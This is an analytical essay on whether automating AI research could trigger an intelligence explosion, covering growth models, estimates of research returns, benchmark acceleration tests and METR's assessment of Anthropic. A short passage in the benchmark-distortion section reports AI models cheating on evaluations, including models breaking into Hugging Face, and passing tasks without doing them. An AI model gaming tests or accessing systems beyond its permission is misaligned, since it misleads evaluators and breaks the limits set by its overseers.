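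Such a curve can still be useful before it fails. Ord compares it to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well even though the process later levels off. If software could improve a millionfold before reaching some limit, an accelerating curve might fit most of that improvement. The model can therefore help predict whether progress will speed up, but not where it will end.

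Even if we knew *r* exactly, the date would be uncertain because discoveries arrive at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues model ideas as arriving at random and find that this leaves the threshold at *r* = 1 but spreads out the dates. If each idea doubles software quality, the average blow-up time is 19 months, with a 5 per cent chance that it is under 9.7 months and a 5 per cent chance that it is over 31.9. If each idea improves the software by only 1 per cent, the randomness averages out and the same range narrows to between 15.5 and 17.9 months. Nobody knows which case is closer to real AI research.

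### How researchers estimate *r*

Nobody has watched a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate *r* from the years in which people did the work. During a period when software improves at a steady rate, the push from growing effort must exactly offset the drag from harder ideas. That gives a simple formula:

*r* = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues start from one estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, since staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth gives log 3 / log 3, so *r* is 1, exactly on the boundary between running away and fading.

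Other estimates of *r* are higher or lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite one for the whole process of developing a model, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, that would make *r* about 2.1. Another estimate covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text. It puts the yearly gain for the biggest models at 2.5-fold, which would make *r* about 0.83. The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things as progress. Much of the remaining gap comes from secrecy, because companies have published little about how they divide research spending between staff and machines or, since 2024, about the compute behind their models.

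Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, has done much of the research on this feedback loop. His 2025 Forethought paper with Daniel Eth, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measures research effort by the number of human researchers. Eth and Davidson find that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, so *r* is probably above 1. They conclude that the first AI systems that can fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power.

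Chan and colleagues build on estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who wrote the 2025 article *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. One estimate that Chan and colleagues cite has a 90 per cent interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The loop fades at the low end of that range and accelerates very rapidly at the high end.

Li and colleagues fit a smooth probability curve to this interval and get a 74 per cent chance that *r* exceeds 1. When it does, the median time to blow-up is about 17 months, but 15 per cent of these cases take more than five years. The average time is infinite because values of *r* barely above 1 produce enormously long waits. These figures depend on the interval and the curve that Li and colleagues chose.

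The two exponents also matter separately. Ord says λ is at most 1 in Jones's theory, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. That might be reasonable if better software brings cleverer researchers as well as more of them, but it is a strong assumption. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72, each doubling would take 82 per cent as long as the last, and the blow-up would come after about 26 months instead of 19.

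A deeper problem is that all these estimates come from human research and assume that new ideas would get harder to find at the same rate for a thousand automated researchers. Past data cannot test this assumption. It is also hard to use them to separate the effect of more staff from that of more computing, because companies increased both together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

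### Why people in the loop matter so much

The simple rule about *r* applies only when AI supplies all the effort. Suppose instead that it supplies a share *s* of the work, a human staff of constant size supplies the rest, and each can partly make up for a shortage of the other. In a common formula for such a mixture, *E* rises only as *A*^*s*, and the condition for acceleration becomes:

*s* × *r* > 1

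AI would have to supply at least 72 per cent of the work if *r* is 1.39, and at least 91 per cent if *r* is 1.1. Below the required share, AI still makes research faster than it would otherwise be, but the growth rate falls if staff and other inputs stop growing.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that enough machines can make up for any shortage of people. If some steps must wait for a person, the limit is much tighter. Suppose people spend 10 per cent of a project's working time choosing experiments and judging results, and AI makes the other 90 per cent instantaneous. The project then runs ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI makes it any faster. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate eventually falls however high *r* is. Removing nine-tenths of the remaining human work would raise the maximum speedup to a hundredfold, but eliminating the limit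 would require removing all of that work or speeding it up along with the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within software, which they expect to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no compute, training would still use half as much as before, so overall efficiency could only double. Gains are also limited where little room for improvement remains. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50 per cent of the chip's full speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. The researchers expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

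A laboratory could therefore record a sharp acceleration that later fades, and the first months of that acceleration might look the same as the start of a lasting one.

### Whether the present loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out in September how strong the feedback is now. They follow a gain in capability once round the loop and ask whether it comes back larger or smaller. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark tests. The loop sustains an acceleration if:

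(return to research) × (research effort added per index point) × (index points added by better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the ratio *r* from the human record, which they put at about 1. For the last term, they use the past relationship between training compute and index scores, assuming that better algorithms act like more compute. The index has gained about 6.5 points each time compute has grown by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so one more point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency and, with a return of 1, roughly 15 per cent more research effort. If each new point adds less research effort than that, each round of the loop produces a smaller gain than the last.

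They then compare this threshold with what Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In a survey the company published in April 2026, staff estimated that they got about four times as much done with AI as without it, a fourfold uplift. Going from no uplift to fourfold over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold uplift.

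Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they point out that research needs more than labour. Both corrections would make the measured feedback even weaker. But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect of each additional point is rising. The latest models could therefore be closer to the threshold than the average suggests, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing it soon.

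The return to research is the least certain number in the calculation. If it were 1.39, as Chan and colleagues estimate, the threshold would fall to about 11 per cent and the conclusion would still hold. If it were 2.1, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, and a true fourfold uplift would be enough to reach it. A twofold uplift, the top of the range that technical workers reported to METR in another survey, comes to only about 4 per cent per point and would fall below the threshold in every case. There is also reason to think the return is now below 1. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year.

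This is the best available test of whether the loop already sustains itself, and it suggests that the loop probably does not. The result is consistent with METR's later estimate that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before, because AI, like a better tool, can double the pace of research once without causing further acceleration.

### Diminishing returns

The computer scientist Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales gave the classic argument that self-improvement will fade. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, observes that AI systems usually improve quickly at first and then hardly at all. A machine might redesign itself infinitely often and still not get far. If each generation adds half as much as the last, he writes, intelligence never gets beyond double its starting level:

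1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

The sum is correct, but it depends on how fast the gains shrink. If the successive gains were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, each generation would also add less than the one before, yet the total would eventually pass any limit. Diminishing returns put a ceiling on intelligence only if the gains shrink fast enough.

The growth model already accounts for diminishing returns through β, which measures how quickly they set in. Chan and colleagues estimate that β is slightly above 1, so each doubling of software quality would take a research team of fixed size about twice as long as the one before. Software quality runs away in their model only because the workforce grows even faster than the difficulty. Walsh cites a stronger version of the objection from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who argued in 2011 that understanding the mind requires ever more specialized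 knowledge and ever more complex theories. In the model, this would mean that β rises over time, so *r* could be above 1 when measured over the last few years and still fall below 1 later. The present data don't rule this out.

Walsh also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's own ability to learn. In 2016 he could say that deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech without improving deep learning itself. That evidence is much weaker now that AlphaEvolve has found algorithms that help train the model it runs on. His distinction still matters to some extent, because it concerns whether such gains remain occasional or lead to further gains. Walsh did expect superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves".

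Progress could still accelerate with *r* below 1, because AI can improve more than software. Davidson and three co-authors published a more general theory in 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize. It covers several technologies that help to improve one another, as well as profits that pay for more chips. If making software 1 per cent better raises the amount of further software improvement by 0.8 per cent, which is almost exactly the *r* = 0.8 case in the table, software progress fades on its own. But if chip design has the same weak feedback, and a 1 per cent gain in either technology also raises the rate of improvement in the other by 0.3 per cent, the combined figure is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. This is above 1, so the two together accelerate. In the general theory, this figure is the largest eigenvalue of a table that lists the effect of every technology on every other. The wider loops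 are slower, though, because a company has to earn the money and build the chips first.

### Delays between rounds of improvement

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, with each tiny improvement contributing immediately to the next. Ord objects that real improvement comes in rounds, because a person or an AI has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can contribute to the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time and notes that it can be months or years.

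If every round of improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, software quality cannot become infinite by any date, because only finitely many rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount, however large. Ord imagines a system that multiplies its ability by a huge and growing factor in every round, while the rounds shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Its ability never becomes infinite, because the total time grows without limit as rounds are added. A system that gains less and less in each round can still reach infinity in a finite time if its rounds shrink slightly faster. Yudkowsky's ever-shorter doublings reach infinity only because their length shrinks towards zero, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the length of real rounds could do the same.

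Li and colleagues reach a similar result by assuming that an improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it enlarges the research workforce. They prove that any such delay, however short, prevents the blow-up for every value of *r*, provided that no improvement bypasses it. A laboratory may be able to change the software around a model far faster than it can train a new one, but Ord's argument still applies as long as every way of improving the system takes some minimum time.

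This objection is close to decisive against a mathematical singularity but weak against an intelligence explosion, because growth that never becomes infinite can still be faster than exponential. Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current level. If this growth were continuous, ability would reach infinity in finite time. In rounds of fixed length, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each round took six months, ability would grow more than three-million-fold in two and a half years.

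The delayed model behaves in much the same way. With a three-month delay and *r* at 1.39, Li and colleagues find that the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system that had improved 100-fold would reach a 10,000-fold improvement after about 6.4 months and a 100-million-fold improvement after about 12.8. Limits on computing, data or physics would presumably curb this growth, but the delay alone would not give people much time.

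Ord notes that continuous progress can also grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite, if *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* times its logarithm. Kurzweil, though associated with the singularity, preferred this form because he thought it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

A company could also weaken the loop by assigning some of its automated researchers to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues find that, in the model without delays, diverting a constant share of the workforce only postpones the blow-up. Under Chan and colleagues' estimates, diverting half would make the wait about 2.6 times as long. To turn the runaway into ordinary exponential growth, the company would have to divert more of the workforce as its software improved, reaching 47 per cent once the software was ten times as good as today's and 85 per cent once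 it was a thousand times as good.

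## Whether public measures show acceleration

People outside the AI companies cannot directly observe software quality or research effort, two variables in the growth model, so they look for acceleration in the test scores of released AI models.

### Telling a curve from a straight line

Analysts usually choose a scale on which steady progress makes a straight line. If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, for example, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time. They then fit curves of several shapes to the scores. With *y* as the score and *t* as time, the two extremes are:

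straight line: *y* = *a* + *bt*

hyperbola: *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*)

The straight line has a constant rate of progress, *b*. The hyperbola keeps getting steeper and reaches infinity at the date *t*₀, much as the growth model does when *r* is above 1. A broken line is an intermediate case, with one constant slope up to some date and a different constant slope after it.

A close fit to past scores is weak evidence that a trend line is right. A line whose slope can change partway always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it can keep the same slope throughout, and random variation in the scores lets it fit better. A fairer test is to fit each line to only the earlier scores and measure how far its predictions are from the later ones. A line that changed slope to match random variation will usually have larger errors.

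### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests are useful for only a few years. Once models get nearly everything right, a test is saturated and can't distinguish a good model from a better one. Researchers then write a harder test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, so nobody can draw a long trend line through both.

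The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this problem by combining 37 benchmarks into one score, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* If enough models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how far apart the two are in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built on a comparable scale:

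chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. A computer searches for the values that best match all the recorded answers.

Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, a gain of about 17 points a year. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, but has heard that this estimate is slightly too high. It would mean a gain of 11 points in eight months, which is also about 17 a year. On these figures, progress was fast but did not speed up between 2024 and the spring of 2026.

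On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos looked like six months of progress made in two. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that both results come from the same Anthropic data. The outside estimate compares Mythos with models from every company, while Anthropic's chart compares it only with earlier Claude models. Anthropic had been behind its competitors, so some of its gain may have been catching up.

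The index becomes unreliable when the best models correctly answer nearly all of its hardest questions. In the formula, a perfect score is consistent with any sufficiently high ability θ, so the data no longer set an upper limit on θ.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

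chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

In this formula, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon means METR expects the agent to succeed half the time on a task that takes a person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the person. METR can read an 80 per cent horizon off the same curve, and it is always shorter.

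*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4's 50 per cent horizon in March 2023 at about four minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values from METR's data file, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
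|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

At a 50 per cent success rate, Opus 4.6's time horizon appears to be twice as long as GPT-5.2's, but at 80 per cent it is hardly longer. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with too few failures to set a tight upper bound. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

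The next model, Mythos, was even harder to measure. When METR added an early version on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, the longest of which takes a person about 30 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that the suite still has plenty of room to measure 80 per cent horizons. Todd had predicted an 80 per cent horizon of about six hours for Mythos and said the result would be an important sign of whether progress was accelerating. Naam gives the measured value as four hours, which is less than Todd predicted but more than three times the figure for Opus 4.6 two months earlier.

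On 20 November, METR released a new set of measurements that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some abilities as still improving exponentially, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no upward bend.

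### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most careful public attempt to find such an acceleration. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were the straight line, the broken line and the hyperbola. Four more bend upwards at various speeds: a straight line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. The last uses one straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models. Reasoning models, of which o1 was OpenAI's first, work through a problem in writing before they answer.

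The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest scores, at least four or five of them, and measured its errors on later ones. Then they added one more score to the fit and repeated the test. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can seem to improve faster. They then checked whether dropping a few observations changed which curve performed best.

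Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of the four measures that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

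WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed a real change.

Hiding later scores keeps analysts from fitting a curve to them, but analysts still choose which curves to test knowing what happened. Few people in early 2024 would have thought to draw a separate line for reasoning models. The success of that pair of lines is good evidence that progress changed pace, but weaker evidence that the new pace will last.

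However, METR found in March 2025 that steady exponential growth fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. Few of those models were reasoning models, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

### One increase in speed or continuing acceleration

Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months until 2024 and every three and a half months after that. On a logarithmic scale, progress has become twice as fast, but it has accelerated only once. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years at the faster pace would make horizons about ten times as long as they would have been at the slower one. If the doubling time then returned to seven months, the gain would remain but the acceleration would be over. In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would keep shrinking.

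The public data fit a single increase in the rate of progress better than continuing acceleration. METR's estimates imply that time horizons doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, every four months from o1 to GPT-5, and every three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. The last change looks like further acceleration, but if GPT-5's horizon was three hours, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 allows a doubling time anywhere from six weeks to seven months. The ECI, which draws on a broader set of tests, rose at about the same rate before and after GPT-5.

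Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, and to companies letting models do more computing per answer and relying more on reinforcement learning during the same months. All three are changes in how people build and run models, so even a doubling in speed from them would not cross Anthropic's acceleration threshold, which requires AI to be the cause.

Todd considers whether Mythos began a second acceleration and gives four possible explanations for its result. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computing, which would bring later progress forward but not sustain the faster pace. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model is about five times as large. Todd finds these two explanations more plausible than the others, which are that AI is learning general skills for long tasks or is already speeding up research,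 but he cannot rule any of them out.

Many people expect time horizons to eventually grow faster, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over weeks should be able to do so over months. Another reader of Todd's article objected that junior programmers who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a large project for years. If longer projects need new skills, the growth in horizons could stay steady or slow down.

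### How much evidence an ideal observer would need

Li and colleagues calculate how soon anyone could tell steady progress from accelerating progress. They imagine an observer who records the arrival of each improvement in the software. If progress is steady, improvements arrive at a constant average rate. If it is accelerating, each improvement raises that rate by the same percentage. The smallest number of improvements that the observer must see is approximately:

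*n*\* ≈ (12*z*²)^(1/3) × *ℓ*^(−2/3)

The value of *z* depends on how often the observer may be wrong. It is 1.645 if false alarms and missed accelerations may each have a probability of at most 5 per cent. The other quantity, *ℓ*, is the logarithm of the factor by which each improvement raises the rate. Weaker acceleration takes longer to detect, but if *ℓ* is an eighth as large, the observer needs only four times as many improvements. Evidence builds up quickly because later waiting times differ more from the steady case than early ones do.

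Suppose each improvement makes the software 5 per cent better, and the growth exponent is 0.39, the difference between λ and β in Chan and colleagues' central estimates. Then *ℓ* = 0.39 × ln(1.05), or about 0.019, so each improvement makes the next arrive about 1.9 per cent sooner. The formula gives 3.19 × 14.0, or roughly 45, improvements before the observer could be confident. By then the software would be nine times as good, slightly more than three doublings, and improvements would be arriving more than twice as often as at the start.

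The next table assumes the same exponent and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The 5 per cent row comes from the formula, and the others use Li and colleagues' exact calculation.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Doublings of software quality | Average months until decision | Average months left before the model's blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
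| 5% | about 45 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 16.6 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Observers get a warning while most of the time remains if progress comes in many small steps, but almost too late to use it if progress comes in a few large leaps.

Real observers have a much harder task than this one, who sees every improvement and knows exactly when it arrived. The improvements are all the same size, and the waits between them are random and independent. The observer also knows the initial rate and how strong the acceleration would be, and any acceleration begins with the first improvement. The observer may decide only once, since checking after every improvement would give more chances for a false alarm. If the initial rate were unknown, Li and colleagues think the observer would need about 1.59 times as many improvements, or about 71 in the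 example, though they have not proved it. If the strength of the acceleration were also unknown, no fixed number of improvements would be enough, because the acceleration could always be too slight to detect with that many.

Public data consist of model releases, each combining an unknown number of improvements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's results for 26 AI systems. Because the record is so short, the lack of a clear upward bend is only weak evidence against continuing acceleration.

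### What can distort the trend

The choice of start date can change a forecast several-fold. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every three and a half months from 2024. Extending both trends from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in November 2025 gives about 18 hours by the end of 2026 at the slower rate and about 64 hours at the faster one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a compromise forecast of 24 hours, made early in 2026. A month later, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

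Changing the tasks can also change the measured trend for the same models. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Fithian finds that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Progress from GPT-4 to o1 covered most of the easier range, and later models had to improve on harder tasks. Correcting for this should therefore make progress since o1 look faster compared with earlier progress, so the uneven scale does not explain the speedup.

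In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample, and that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer must be able to score them. If all the human times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the trend would not change. But an error that grew with task length would distort the trend.

A more serious limitation is that the measures cover only tasks a computer can score. Companies can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, and the three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study mostly test programming and mathematics. METR once rated how messy its tasks were on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts reports that the average for its two main sets was 3.2 and that none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR has found similar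 exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. But it also found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole.

In one of METR's November tasks, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Both tasks call for the kind of judgement that a fully automated laboratory would need. One round of results shows that models are weak at such work, but not whether they are improving at it more slowly.

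Models can also cheat, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. If newer models find more ways to get a passing score without doing the task, and nobody notices, their measured horizons will grow faster than their abilities. METR uses software and manual searches to look for cheating in its runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before it finalizes the score. These checks reduce the error but depend on the reviewers recognizing tricks they may not have seen before.

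The public record is incomplete. METR had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 by August, and it says its list should not be taken as a complete record of the most capable models. Companies also keep some of their best models private. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show just one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise steady rate of progress. The estimate that includes the internal models puts Anthropic's progress at about 1.9 times its earlier rate.

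## What the laboratories' own data show

METR got the scores of those internal models from Anthropic, which had invited it to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. A small team worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This is the source of the November estimate that progress there has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, though the evidence for the doubling is better than the evidence that AI caused it.

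### What METR examined and measured

Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the material it received from Anthropic: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how much more efficient the company's training methods had become, and figures on training compute, staff numbers, lines of code, and spending on running AI agents. METR also saw surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models. METR's findings therefore depend largely on records that Anthropic chose to supply.

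The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR estimates that the present pace is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks, and it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. That drop is consistent with the suspicion that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would not make the world's best AI improve any faster.

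The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the three internal models finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card (a developer's description of how it tested a new model) for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can see where those models fall on METR's chart but can't test them.

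### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. Part of its published argument rules out another cause. If a company began to increase its training compute more steeply, its models would probably improve faster even if its researchers worked as before. METR examined the compute figures and is confident that this did not cause the acceleration. It adds that interviews and surveys of Anthropic's staff are consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

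The 80 per cent figure is for October 2026, and AI's share was probably smaller before then. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic gave a similar account of Mythos Preview, the model that stood out on its index in the spring. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI.

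METR's percentage is easy to misread. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18:

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

AI then multiplied the pace by about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). Splitting the acceleration on a logarithmic scale instead gives about 1.7. So even on METR's central estimates, AI alone has not doubled Anthropic's rate of progress.

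Elimination also works only if the list of alternatives is complete. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the attribution should account for the computing that researchers use for experiments, as well as for training. An idea is worth little until somebody tests it, so a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

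software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles research labour, and the company also raises its computing for experiments to twice what its earlier trend would have given. Progress doubles in speed, but on a logarithmic scale the extra labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the change. If the part that METR credits to AI divides in the same way, AI's share of the whole acceleration falls from 80 per cent to 44 per cent. This is only an illustration, but Tadepalli also arrives at a share below 50 per cent, and he says the result does not depend on this formula.

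One could reasonably credit AI with the past year's extra spending too, on the grounds that AI made it worthwhile. But forecasts depend on where the gain came from. If every doubling of research labour needs a doubling of experimental computing, the loop can run only as fast as Anthropic can get chips.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz reports that METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

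METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to fit it together. Publishing all the evidence would let others test the conclusions but might not produce agreement.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. His reasons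 are plausible, but they apply most strongly to the evidence most likely to convince an outsider.

Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but readers cannot verify this. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

METR's earlier expectations give some reason for that trust. Its team had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute. Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. People are less likely to have talked themselves into a finding they did not expect, though they can still misread the data, particularly when the company under study has selected it.

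### Why staff can feel twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures than METR's twofold estimate. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using the Mythos 5 model.

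METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. But even if every answer were accurate, Anthropic would not advance 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *k* and leaves the rest unchanged:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If 55 per cent of the work (*p*) goes 12 times as fast (*k*), the whole job goes 2.02 times as fast. With a *k* of 6, it goes 1.85 times as fast, so doubling people's productivity on that part of the work raises the overall pace by only 9 per cent. Even if that part took no time, the whole job would go only 2.22 times as fast. The 55 per cent is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has published a measurement of the real share.

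Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates uplift without asking anybody how productive they feel. He begins with Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula then gives:

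uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This formula assumes that extra code can substitute moderately well for other research work, such as thinking and writing. Kwa finds that how well it substitutes hardly matters.

| How easily code substitutes for other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
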